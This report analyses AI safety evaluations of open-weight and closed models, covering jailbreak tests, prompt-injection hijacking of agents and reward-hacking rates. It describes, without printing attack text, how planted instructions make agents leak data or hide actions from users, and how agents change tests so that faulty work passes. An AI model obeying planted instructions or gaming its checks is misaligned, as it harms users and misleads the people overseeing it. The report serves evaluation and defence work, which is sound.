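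### How CAISI set up the GLM-5.2 tests

CAISI documented its configurations much more fully in its July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which compares US models run as hosted services with Chinese models run from downloaded weights. The other Chinese models were DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The US models in the safeguard tests were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. These US models had the same protections as their public versions, including any domain-specific classifiers the developer had set up.

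CAISI also tried to make its copy of GLM-5.2 match the one Z.ai runs. Companies often serve a quantised model, in which each weight uses fewer bits, to save memory and computing power. Z.ai appears to serve an 8-bit version, so CAISI used that instead of the 16-bit original. It followed Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced the company's scores on one science benchmark and one mathematics benchmark.

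These checks make it unlikely that a faulty installation distorted the results. But they concern the model's abilities, so they cannot show whether Z.ai's service would have blocked requests that the weights alone answer. CAISI did not query Z.ai's API, and its warning about other channels applies especially to security and safeguard tests.

To measure the most that the US models could do, CAISI used another configuration for the capability tests, running Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled and only the trained refusals active. The assessment therefore covers two configurations of Opus 4.8, and a reader who takes its cyber ability from the capability charts and its caution from the safeguard charts is combining results from different systems. The public version may not be usable for some of the tasks in the capability tests.

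### Four configurations and one missing subtraction

A closed model can run with or without system-level safeguards, and an open-weight model can run on a user's machine or on its developer's service. CAISI published safeguard results for two of these four configurations.

| Model | Trained refusals only | With the developer's system-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| US closed models | Used in capability tests, but no safeguard scores published | Safeguards tested through cloud APIs |
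| GLM-5.2 | Safeguards tested on downloaded weights | Z.ai's API, not tested |

The published gap is the attack success rate of the self-hosted open model minus that of the closed model's public service. If the rate for the closed model without system-level safeguards were also known, the gap would split into two parts:

model-level difference = open model self-hosted − closed model without system-level safeguards

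system-level difference = closed model without system-level safeguards − closed model as a service

published gap = model-level difference + system-level difference

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing rate can matter. Suppose a report finds that attacks succeed 60% of the time against a self-hosted open model and 10% of the time against a closed service. At least two different situations could produce these results.

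| | Closed developer relies on training | Closed developer relies on filters |
|---|---|---|
| Open model self-hosted | 60% | 60% |
| Closed model without system-level safeguards | 15% | 50% |
| Closed model as a service | 10% | 10% |
| Model-level difference | 45 points | 10 points |
| System-level difference | 5 points | 40 points |

The published gap is 50 points in both columns. In one, the closed developer has trained its model to resist attacks far better than the open model does. In the other, the two models are almost equally weak, and the filters account for most of the gap. The missing rate could even be 70%, in which case the closed model's training would be worse than the open model's, but the closed service would still appear much more resistant in the report.

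Testing the open model on its developer's API would show how the two services compare, which is a separate question. Subtracting the system-level difference from the open model's rate would not give the answer, because a filter's effect in percentage points depends on how many harmful answers reach it. In the right-hand column, the closed developer's filters stop four fifths of the harmful answers, which reduces the rate from 50% to 10%. Filters of the same strength would reduce the open model's rate from 60% to 12%, so the 10-point difference between the models would shrink to 2 points between the services.

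One of the two gaps in CAISI's table is easier to fill than the other, because any tester can buy access to Z.ai's API. Filling the other gap means testing a closed model without its system-level safeguards, which requires the developer's cooperation. CAISI evidently had that cooperation for three of the US models.

CAISI's capability results give some idea of what the missing safeguard scores might look like in one area. In ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, a model is given a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and must build the most powerful exploit it can. With system-level safeguards disabled, Opus 4.8 reached 38% of the possible milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 41%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. A model that consistently refused could not have scored so well, so the two US models' training did not reliably stop them from developing exploits.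 If their public versions block these tasks, that must be largely because of the system-level safeguards.

In biology, too, much of the gap may come from system-level safeguards. In FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, API filters stopped most biological requests before the four closed models could answer them. CAISI's comparison included none of these four models, but it did include others from the developers of two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

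### Readers who can use the comparison

CAISI's comparison is most useful to an organisation deciding whether to buy access to a US model or run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, because the organisation could use either of the setups compared. If it runs GLM-5.2 without adding safeguards, it will get only the refusals that CAISI measured.

A self-hosting organisation may also add safeguards, and then the results no longer describe its system. In July 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in ordinary language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Other companies can also retrain the model itself. Ticong mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei produced with Zhejiang University. Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats.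 If a hospital runs such a version behind a classifier, CAISI did not test that configuration.

Some self-hosting users want fewer refusals. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack after a commercial frontier model refused to help. In a safeguard test, that refusal would count in the commercial model's favour if the request looked malicious, even though it gave the defenders a reason to use another model.

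The comparison is much less useful to a customer of Z.ai's own service, who may have protections that the download lacks. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, showed how the two channels differ. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Once Z.ai published the weights, it could no longer choose who used the model.

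The gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models does not show that Z.ai trains its models worse by that amount. Comparing the Chinese models with each other is a much better way to judge training, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in the same way. Where GLM-5.2 refused more often than the other two, the cause must lie mainly in the weights. Political censorship in DeepSeek's models also appears to come from the models themselves rather than an external filter, because, as Ticong points out, they repeated Chinese state narratives when they ran locally.

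Even the self-hosted results understate how easily a determined user could misuse the model. CAISI calls them a lower bound because its testers used only prompts and left the weights unchanged.

### GLM-5.2's mixed results

GLM-5.2 did well on some kinds of request and badly on others. CAISI's cyber safeguard test consists of 30 single prompts on topics such as planning attacks, sabotage and evading security software. Defenders and attackers both need many of the same cyber tasks, so CAISI gave every prompt a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent the prompts to each model without a jailbreak and then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model.

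GLM-5.2 refused most of the prompts both times. CAISI also had graders count the relevant details in each response, since a model can comply with a request and still produce little of use. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses less detailed, which resembles the "jailbreak tax" mentioned in connection with FAR.AI's leaderboard.

With only 30 prompts, each answer moves the result by 3.3 percentage points. Even a model that refused all 30 could comply with up to about 10% of similar prompts. This limit comes from the same calculation used for FAR.AI's unsuccessful searches. The test can distinguish a model that refuses most malicious prompts from one that answers most of them, but it cannot reliably rank two cautious models.

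Testing with public jailbreaks may also favour hosted models. A developer can block a prompt on a hosted model as soon as it starts to circulate, but cannot change weights that users have already downloaded. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks is therefore probably due more to its training than a similar result for a hosted model would be. However, someone attacking a self-hosted copy can try new prompts indefinitely without losing an account.

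The result for exploit development was the opposite. CAISI gave the models ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Although there were only ten tasks, each was long, and the model could have refused at any point.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but far more than the US models, and its answers contained more detail than theirs. As in the cyber test, public jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how specific their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct.

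CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", but found that the model was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Its refusals of the malicious cyber prompts are still important, because they came from a downloaded Chinese model with no filters around it. A year earlier, R1-0528 had answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak. The two sets of requests differ, so the results do not measure progress, but they make it hard to argue that weak refusals are unavoidable in open-weight models used as released.

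Two other CAISI evaluations of Chinese models from this period include no jailbreak test, so they can't be used to track the models' safeguards. The December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability, censorship and adoption, and the May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capability and cost.

### Why SaferAI saw no refusals

The nonprofit SaferAI seems to contradict CAISI. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

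The most likely explanation is how the testers framed the tasks. CAISI made the purpose of its 30 cyber prompts obvious. Benchmarks of offensive cyber tasks usually set a technical problem, such as finding a flaw in a program, and may not indicate whether a criminal or a security team is asking. GLM-5.2 behaved the same way in CAISI's exploit tasks as in SaferAI's tests, and CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive work when the request is not openly malicious.

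A rough parallel is a locksmith's assistant who refuses to explain how to break into a neighbour's house but will open a lock on the workbench, although a burglar could use the result. A report that counted refusals of the first request would differ greatly from one that counted locks opened for the second, even though both described the same assistant.

The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, which implies that it refused some, but SaferAI recorded no refusals. The "dual-use" label on SaferAI's tasks suggests that they also had legitimate purposes, and they may have been less alarming than CAISI's questions. CAISI keeps its biology questions private, so outsiders cannot compare the wording.

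A model can be right to help with a dual-use task. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, need this kind of help every day. A safeguard can keep it from criminals only by also refusing some of these professionals or by finding out who is asking. A hosted service can check accounts, as OpenAI does for its most advanced cyber work, but with the weights alone, a refusal can depend only on the text of the conversation. An open-weight developer therefore largely has to choose between allowing these tasks for all users and refusing them altogether.

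Claude's refusals also left SaferAI without a complete score for Opus 4.7's cyber ability. The missing result should not count as zero, because a model may be able to do work that it declines. CAISI obtained an ExploitBench score for the later Opus 4.8, but only with the system-level safeguards disabled. If SaferAI used the public version of Opus 4.7, such safeguards may well have caused many of the refusals that stopped its benchmark. The Next Web does not say which version SaferAI used or how it ran GLM-5.2, so the contrast between the two models could again be partly due to their deployment channels.

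### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI next examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help with exploit development and did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). This matches GLM-5.2's behaviour on exploit tasks. The institutes reported no separate test with openly malicious prompts, so Kimi K3 may refuse those, as GLM-5.2 mostly did.

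The tested configuration of Kimi K3 is less clear than that of GLM-5.2. When the institutes first published the assessment on 23 July 2026, Moonshot had released the model but not its weights, which it planned to publish by 27 July. The institutes must therefore have tested either a hosted version or weights they received early. They say that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited which tests they ran, but do not describe that setup. If they used Moonshot's own service with its normal protections, the finding would be more damaging to the company than the same finding from downloaded weights, because it would mean that neither the model's training nor the service's protections prevented the work.

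UK AISI and CAISI also disabled the closed US models' system-level safeguards in this assessment to measure the most those models could do, so it is mainly a comparison of ability. The same tests produced no statement about the US models' safeguards to match the one about Kimi K3's. With their filters off, the US models attempted the same tasks and got further than Kimi K3.

Reports on GLM-5.3 need the same caution. The security firm Irregular found that it refused none of the offensive tasks it received, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular. Astra could not have completed those nine if it had refused, so a lack of refusals in such tests does not by itself distinguish the Chinese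 model from the US one. The comparison depends on whether a member of the public could get the same help from Astra's normal service.

Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, compared jailbreaks of GLM-5.3 and Claude directly in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests and never succeeded against "safeguarded Claude models". If "safeguarded" covers Claude's system-level protections, the result again combines differences in training and filters. The result supports Anthropic's claim that an attacker would find GLM-5.3 much easier to use than Claude's public service, but it does not show how well Claude's weights would resist the same techniques without the protections around them.

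### When the tester can read the reasoning

Deployment channels also differ in how much of a model's output they reveal. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole reasoning trace, or chain of thought, whereas the host of a closed model can hide the trace or show only a summary. In a study Superagent published in July 2026, visible reasoning traces account for part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models.

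Suppose the homework tutor from the earlier example solves an exercise in its trace and then refuses to give the pupil the solution. A tester who grades all the text finds a complete solution and records a successful attack. If the host hides the trace, the tester sees only the refusal and records a failure. Two tutors that produce the same text can therefore get opposite scores if only one host hides the trace.

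Such results are valid, because a pupil who can read the trace has the solution. In an assessment of a self-hosted model, harmful details are as serious in the trace as in the answer. But in a comparison of how well two developers train their models to refuse, hiding the trace counts as another protection provided by the service. A tester can keep these questions separate by scoring traces and final answers separately, and by comparing models only on their final answers when one model's trace is hidden.

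## Hijacking of agents

Someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model has a strong reason to remove its safeguards, but resistance to hijacking protects the person who runs the model. Suppose a travel agency downloads an open-weight model to read customers' emails and change their bookings. A stranger could send an email with hidden instructions that make the agent reply with other customers' passport details. The agency has no reason to remove the model's resistance to such instructions, and it may add its own protections.

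Tests of downloaded weights are more useful for hijacking than for jailbreaks, because in a hijacking the defender chooses which model to run. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the security company Gray Swan, told reporters that a business hosting an open-weight model wants "reasonable alignment built in" by default, according to iAfrica.

Open weights still give one advantage to a hijacker who knows which model an agent uses: he can download the same model and test attacks on it unnoticed until one works.

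Open and closed models share the weakness that makes hijacking possible. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) explains that an agent generally receives its developer's instructions and outside data, such as emails or web pages, as one combined input. An attacker can therefore hijack the agent by putting text in that data that the model treats as an instruction.

### CAISI's simulated workspace

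In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI found that agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using US frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

A business cannot work out from the ratio alone how often attacks succeed. Rates of 1% and 12% would give the same ratio as rates of 8% and 96%. If CAISI divided one average rate by the other, the US rate was at most 8.3%, because 12 times any higher figure would exceed 100%.

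CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 describes the test in more detail. Each agent works in a simulated office with tools for handling made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides an attack in one of these and checks whether the agent carries out all or part of the attacker's task. The test with public attacks used four attacker tasks and three hiding places.

For each model, task and hiding place, CAISI picked whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on a development set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success on new ones. This imitates an attacker who practises first. Using new scenarios also prevents luck from inflating the result. If all 31 attacks really worked 5% of the time, and a tester tried each on the same 20 scenarios and reported the best result, there would be about a 91% chance that the reported attack had succeeded at least three times, a rate of 15%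 or more.

Even the best public attacks failed to hijack GLM-5.2. This is a good result for a downloaded model with no added filters, but all 31 attacks were static, meaning they were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the model's responses.

An earlier CAISI experiment shows how much new attacks can raise the success rate of hijacking. CAISI tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated environments from ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks in the office environment to develop attacks specifically for this model, and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging environments without being adapted to them.

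CAISI therefore also attacked GLM-5.2 with an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the US closed models. The evidence for this ranking is thin, since the test covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, with five independent runs.

The US models' lead may also come partly from the filters around them. Filters can greatly reduce hijacking, as a test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 shows. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 simulated browser environments. Without added safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with reasoning on. With Anthropic's strongest protections, which check incoming content for planted instructions and block dangerous actions, the rate fell to 0.08%. For Mythos 5, it fell from 29.7% to zero.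 Only 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 without these protections, so it relied on them much less.

Those figures are for Anthropic's Cowork product. CAISI used a cloud API, where the same protections may not have been running. One option for businesses that host their own models is Meta's LlamaFirewall, which, according to VentureBeat, combines a classifier with an automated auditor and made attacks in AgentDojo succeed less often.

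### A competition with the filters off

CAISI and the UK institute also worked with Gray Swan on a public competition, which compares the models themselves more evenly because the organisers asked vendors to turn off any filters that normally ran on their APIs. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment published no safeguard scores for closed models with these filters off.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, four of them open-weight. The 41 scenarios included agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants knew more than real attackers usually do, because they could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. However, they controlled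 only one piece of the data the agent read, such as an email or a web page.

In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user. For example, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read, leave it out of the summary and report that nothing urgent had arrived. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes the question behind the competition as whether an attacker can take over an agent without the user noticing. Attacks that caused the harmful action but left visible signs generally did not count, so the success rates understate how often agents followed planted instructions.

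Participants hijacked every model at least once. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The paper calculates the success rate from all attempts, which is fairer because people mostly submit attacks that already appear to have worked.

By this measure, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 was in between, at 4.8%. Participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

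Much of Gemini's high rate came from scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen. In these, 16.2% of hijacking attempts succeeded. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 were not tested on these scenarios because they cannot process images. Gemini would still have ranked last if the scenarios were excluded, but by a much smaller margin.

The organisers also used different settings across models, turning reasoning off for most but leaving it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they later reused a selection of successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without, so reasoning may have helped slightly. But in Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

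The participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. The organisers hid the models' names to limit bias, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. Each model's rate also stayed fairly constant as attempts accumulated, so uneven attention is unlikely to explain the large differences between models.

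General ability did not explain the differences in attack success rates well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but their attack success rates differed widely. Across all the models, those with higher scores had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. The developer's training methods appear to matter more.

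CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights a difference in how well reused attacks transfer between models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, but none of the selected attacks that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Practising on a weak open-weight model may therefore help an attacker little against the strongest closed ones, while a business running a weak model is exposed to attacks developed against other models.

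When the organisers ran all 2,679 selected attacks against each model that could process images, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier and only 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The open-weight models were generally easy to hijack, but some closed models were about as easy to hijack with all the models' filters off.

### One success in fifteen attacks

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, covers newer models. In its prompt-injection results, Google's closed models Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest compromise rates, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

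UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes these figures as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. Anthropic's system card reports the same kind of measure for another Gray Swan benchmark and defines it as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within a given number of attempts. On this reading, 94.3% is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks works on Nemotron, not the share of attacks that succeed.

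If each attack had the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Here (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that every attempt fails. With *k* = 15, the tracker's two extreme results correspond to these values of *p*:

Gemini 4 Argon: 1 − (1 − 0.00155)¹⁵ = 2.3%, so *p* is about 0.16%

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 1 − (1 − 0.174)¹⁵ = 94.3%, so *p* is about 17%

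Nemotron's published rate is 41 times Argon's, but its implied rate per attack is about 112 times as high. Allowing more attempts narrows the ratio because no model's rate can exceed 100%.

The formula is only a rough guide, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If every attack works in one of ten scenarios and none works in the other nine, the success rate per attempt is 10%. The formula then gives a 79% chance of success after 15 attempts, but an attacker who makes 15 attempts in each scenario still succeeds in only one of the ten. Attacks can also resemble each other, so a model that resists one is likely to resist the next.

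Published results for several Claude and GPT models include both the first-attempt rate and the rate after repeated attempts. The table compares the rate after repeated attempts with the formula. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's system card, those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for a later Claude model from VentureBeat, and those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from CAISI.

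| Model | First attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude model from February 2026, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time. CAISI's result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an average over five attacker tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others, and repeating them could not fully close the gap. The average also weights the harmless email and the ransom demand equally, although a business would care much more about the ransom demand.

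Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 contain a more extreme example. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer. With reasoning on and no added safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, whereas the formula would predict at least one success in about nine of the 14 at that rate.

Estimating the success rate of a single attempt from the rate after 15 attempts therefore tends to give too low a figure. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% would imply 1.5% per attempt, about half the measured 3.1%. Estimates from the tracker's results are probably too low as well. Argon's average rate per attempt is likely between 0.16% and 2.3%, and Nemotron's between 17% and 94.3%.

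The choice of attacks can also change how models rank. In the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic reports, Sol was the hardest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models to hijack, with a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests of planted instructions, where the average success rate per attempt was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These differences are small, but they don't support the large advantage Sol has in the Gray Swan benchmark.

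A model can also be at a disadvantage in a comparison if the attacks were developed against it. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the Gray Swan benchmark is not directly comparable with the others, because participants attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks. In its press release for the new tracker, Gray Swan (2026) does not name the models used to develop its attacks or say whether the closed models had their filters on.

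These uncertainties matter more for close results than for the gap between Argon and Nemotron. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones on the tracker's prompt-injection test, and a business should consider this when choosing between a hosted model and a downloaded one. A developer's ranking can also change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition, while its Gemini 4 models have the lowest on the tracker.

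### Cheating without an attacker

The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of completing the task. For example, a coding agent might change a test so that faulty software passes. Nobody has planted instructions in this case, but the user may still rely on work the agent has not done.

| Model | Weights | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
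| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but UA.News reports that two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest cheating rates. The most easily hijacked model, however, was open-weight.

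Small differences among the models with the lowest rates may not mean much. The test has only 25 scenarios, so if each were run once and scored pass or fail, one failure would give a rate of 4%. Gray Swan must have repeated scenarios or given partial scores to arrive at 0.8%. If a model's failures are concentrated in a few scenarios, as successful hijackings often are, one unusual scenario could account for most of the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not for the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

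Two different Google models are near opposite ends of the two rankings. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to planted instructions does not indicate how often Gemini 3.8 Flash would follow them. The travel agency would need both results for the model it planned to use, because an agent that ignores instructions in a stranger's email might still report a booking as changed when it had only found a way to pass the check.

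## Model versions, settings and test dates

Even with both results, the travel agency might use a system that nobody tested. The developer can replace the model behind a product name, customers can change its settings, and the filters around it can change overnight or differ between customers. Readers who compare reports by model name may mistake any of these changes for a difference between developers.

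### A new version can be safer in one domain only

FAR.AI ran its leaderboard tests in two rounds, testing Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, in the week of 13 July. In biology, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, which include explosives and cyberattacks, Timm and colleagues found about as many as before or more, and the random search found more in total.

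The count could drop to zero even if Grok 4.5 still gave harmful biological answers. For example, if ten attacks each worked on 55 of the 72 requests against the old version and on 50 against the new one, all ten would fall below the threshold of 54, and the count would go from ten to zero. The improvement was probably larger than in this example, since API filters blocked most of the biology requests that FAR.AI sent to Grok 4.5 without an attack. This also suggests that the developer may have improved the filters rather than the model's training, and a version number can cover changes to both.

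The testers also allowed Grok 4.5 longer responses than Grok 4.3. A higher limit can only add harmful content, so it cannot explain the improvement in biology. The old limit probably cut off too few responses for the change to explain much of the increase in harmful answers in other areas.

Other developers' new versions also do better on some safety tests and worse on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations, and it resisted planted instructions better than any earlier Claude model on an outside benchmark.

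OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on prompts chosen to be difficult. The share of acceptable responses rose from 79.0% to 82.2% for harassment but fell from 100% to 92.5% for extremism. OpenAI considers most of the declines statistically insignificant. It traced another apparent decline, from 94.3% to 86.8% for hateful content, to a grading fault that penalised the model for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

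### Reasoning and other settings

In Cisco's study of closed models, Conley and Chang ran the same attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off and on. With reasoning on, the multi-turn attack success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%.

The 45-percentage-point difference in the multi-turn results is too large to be due to chance. Cisco held about 97 conversations with each model on average, so even if each conversation counted as only one observation, the margin of error for the difference would be about 12 points. The study lists the two settings as separate models, so the same model ranks as both the weakest and the third weakest of 15 in the multi-turn results.

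According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, reasoning is off by default in Grok 4.1 Fast, so customers who don't change the setting get the version that is easier to jailbreak. They would have had trouble learning this, because Cisco's researchers did not see this kind of effect in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. Conley and Chang want developers to publish the safety effects of such settings alongside capability scores.

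Reasoning may improve protection because the model has more chances to detect a deceptive request and a monitor has more text to check. FAR.AI tested Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, so a customer who chooses a lower level to save money may get weaker protection than the leaderboard indicates.

But reasoning does not always help. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 more often with reasoning on than with it off, so testers have to measure its effect for each model and type of attack.

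Different product names can also refer to the same model with different settings. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it uses extra computing power to work on a problem in parallel. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about Pro, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a product's operator gives the model before the user's first message, also affects how safely the model responds. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own site, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in conversations. A company that builds a product on the API usually writes its own system prompt and may leave such instructions out.

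Developers can change a system message much faster than they can retrain a model. OpenAI uses the system message to tell an agent when it must ask the user for confirmation, partly so that the company can update these rules quickly. API customers can adapt the rules, so one travel agency's GPT-5.5 agent could ask before cancelling a booking while another's cancels it straight away.

Conley and Chang warn that their results do not describe finished products that have their own system prompts and filters. Cisco's Amy Chang told Help Net Security that these protections reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

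### Safeguards that change under one name

The strongest system-level safeguards are fairly recent. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations for harmful content. In July 2025, OpenAI added several layers of safeguards around ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. Timm and colleagues think that the strong results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reflect more than a year of work on these defences, which they consider much more robust than the early versions but still imperfect. A jailbreak test of Claude from early 2025 is therefore very weak evidence about its present filters, and even a test from later that year may have measured a much weaker version of them.

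Developers also change safeguards without changing a model's name. OpenAI updated the protections around GPT-5.5 several times after the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak. For GPT-5.6, the company made such changes routine. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a countermeasure and tests again. Before release, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue automated attacks throughout deployment. If the process works, the GPT-5.6 service will have different defences a few months after launch.

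The model can also change under the same name, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, and notes that the older models' scores may differ slightly from those it published at launch. Two of its system cards can therefore list different scores for what appears to be the same model. Some APIs let customers request a dated version of a model, which helps testers keep the weights constant, but the developer may still update the filters around it.

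Developers' own figures may also leave out the effect of filters. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns might break its rules on harassment. The estimate covers only the model's behaviour, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in the product, where other safeguards also operate. A lower rate in outside tests of ChatGPT would therefore be consistent with OpenAI's estimate.

### One model under two names

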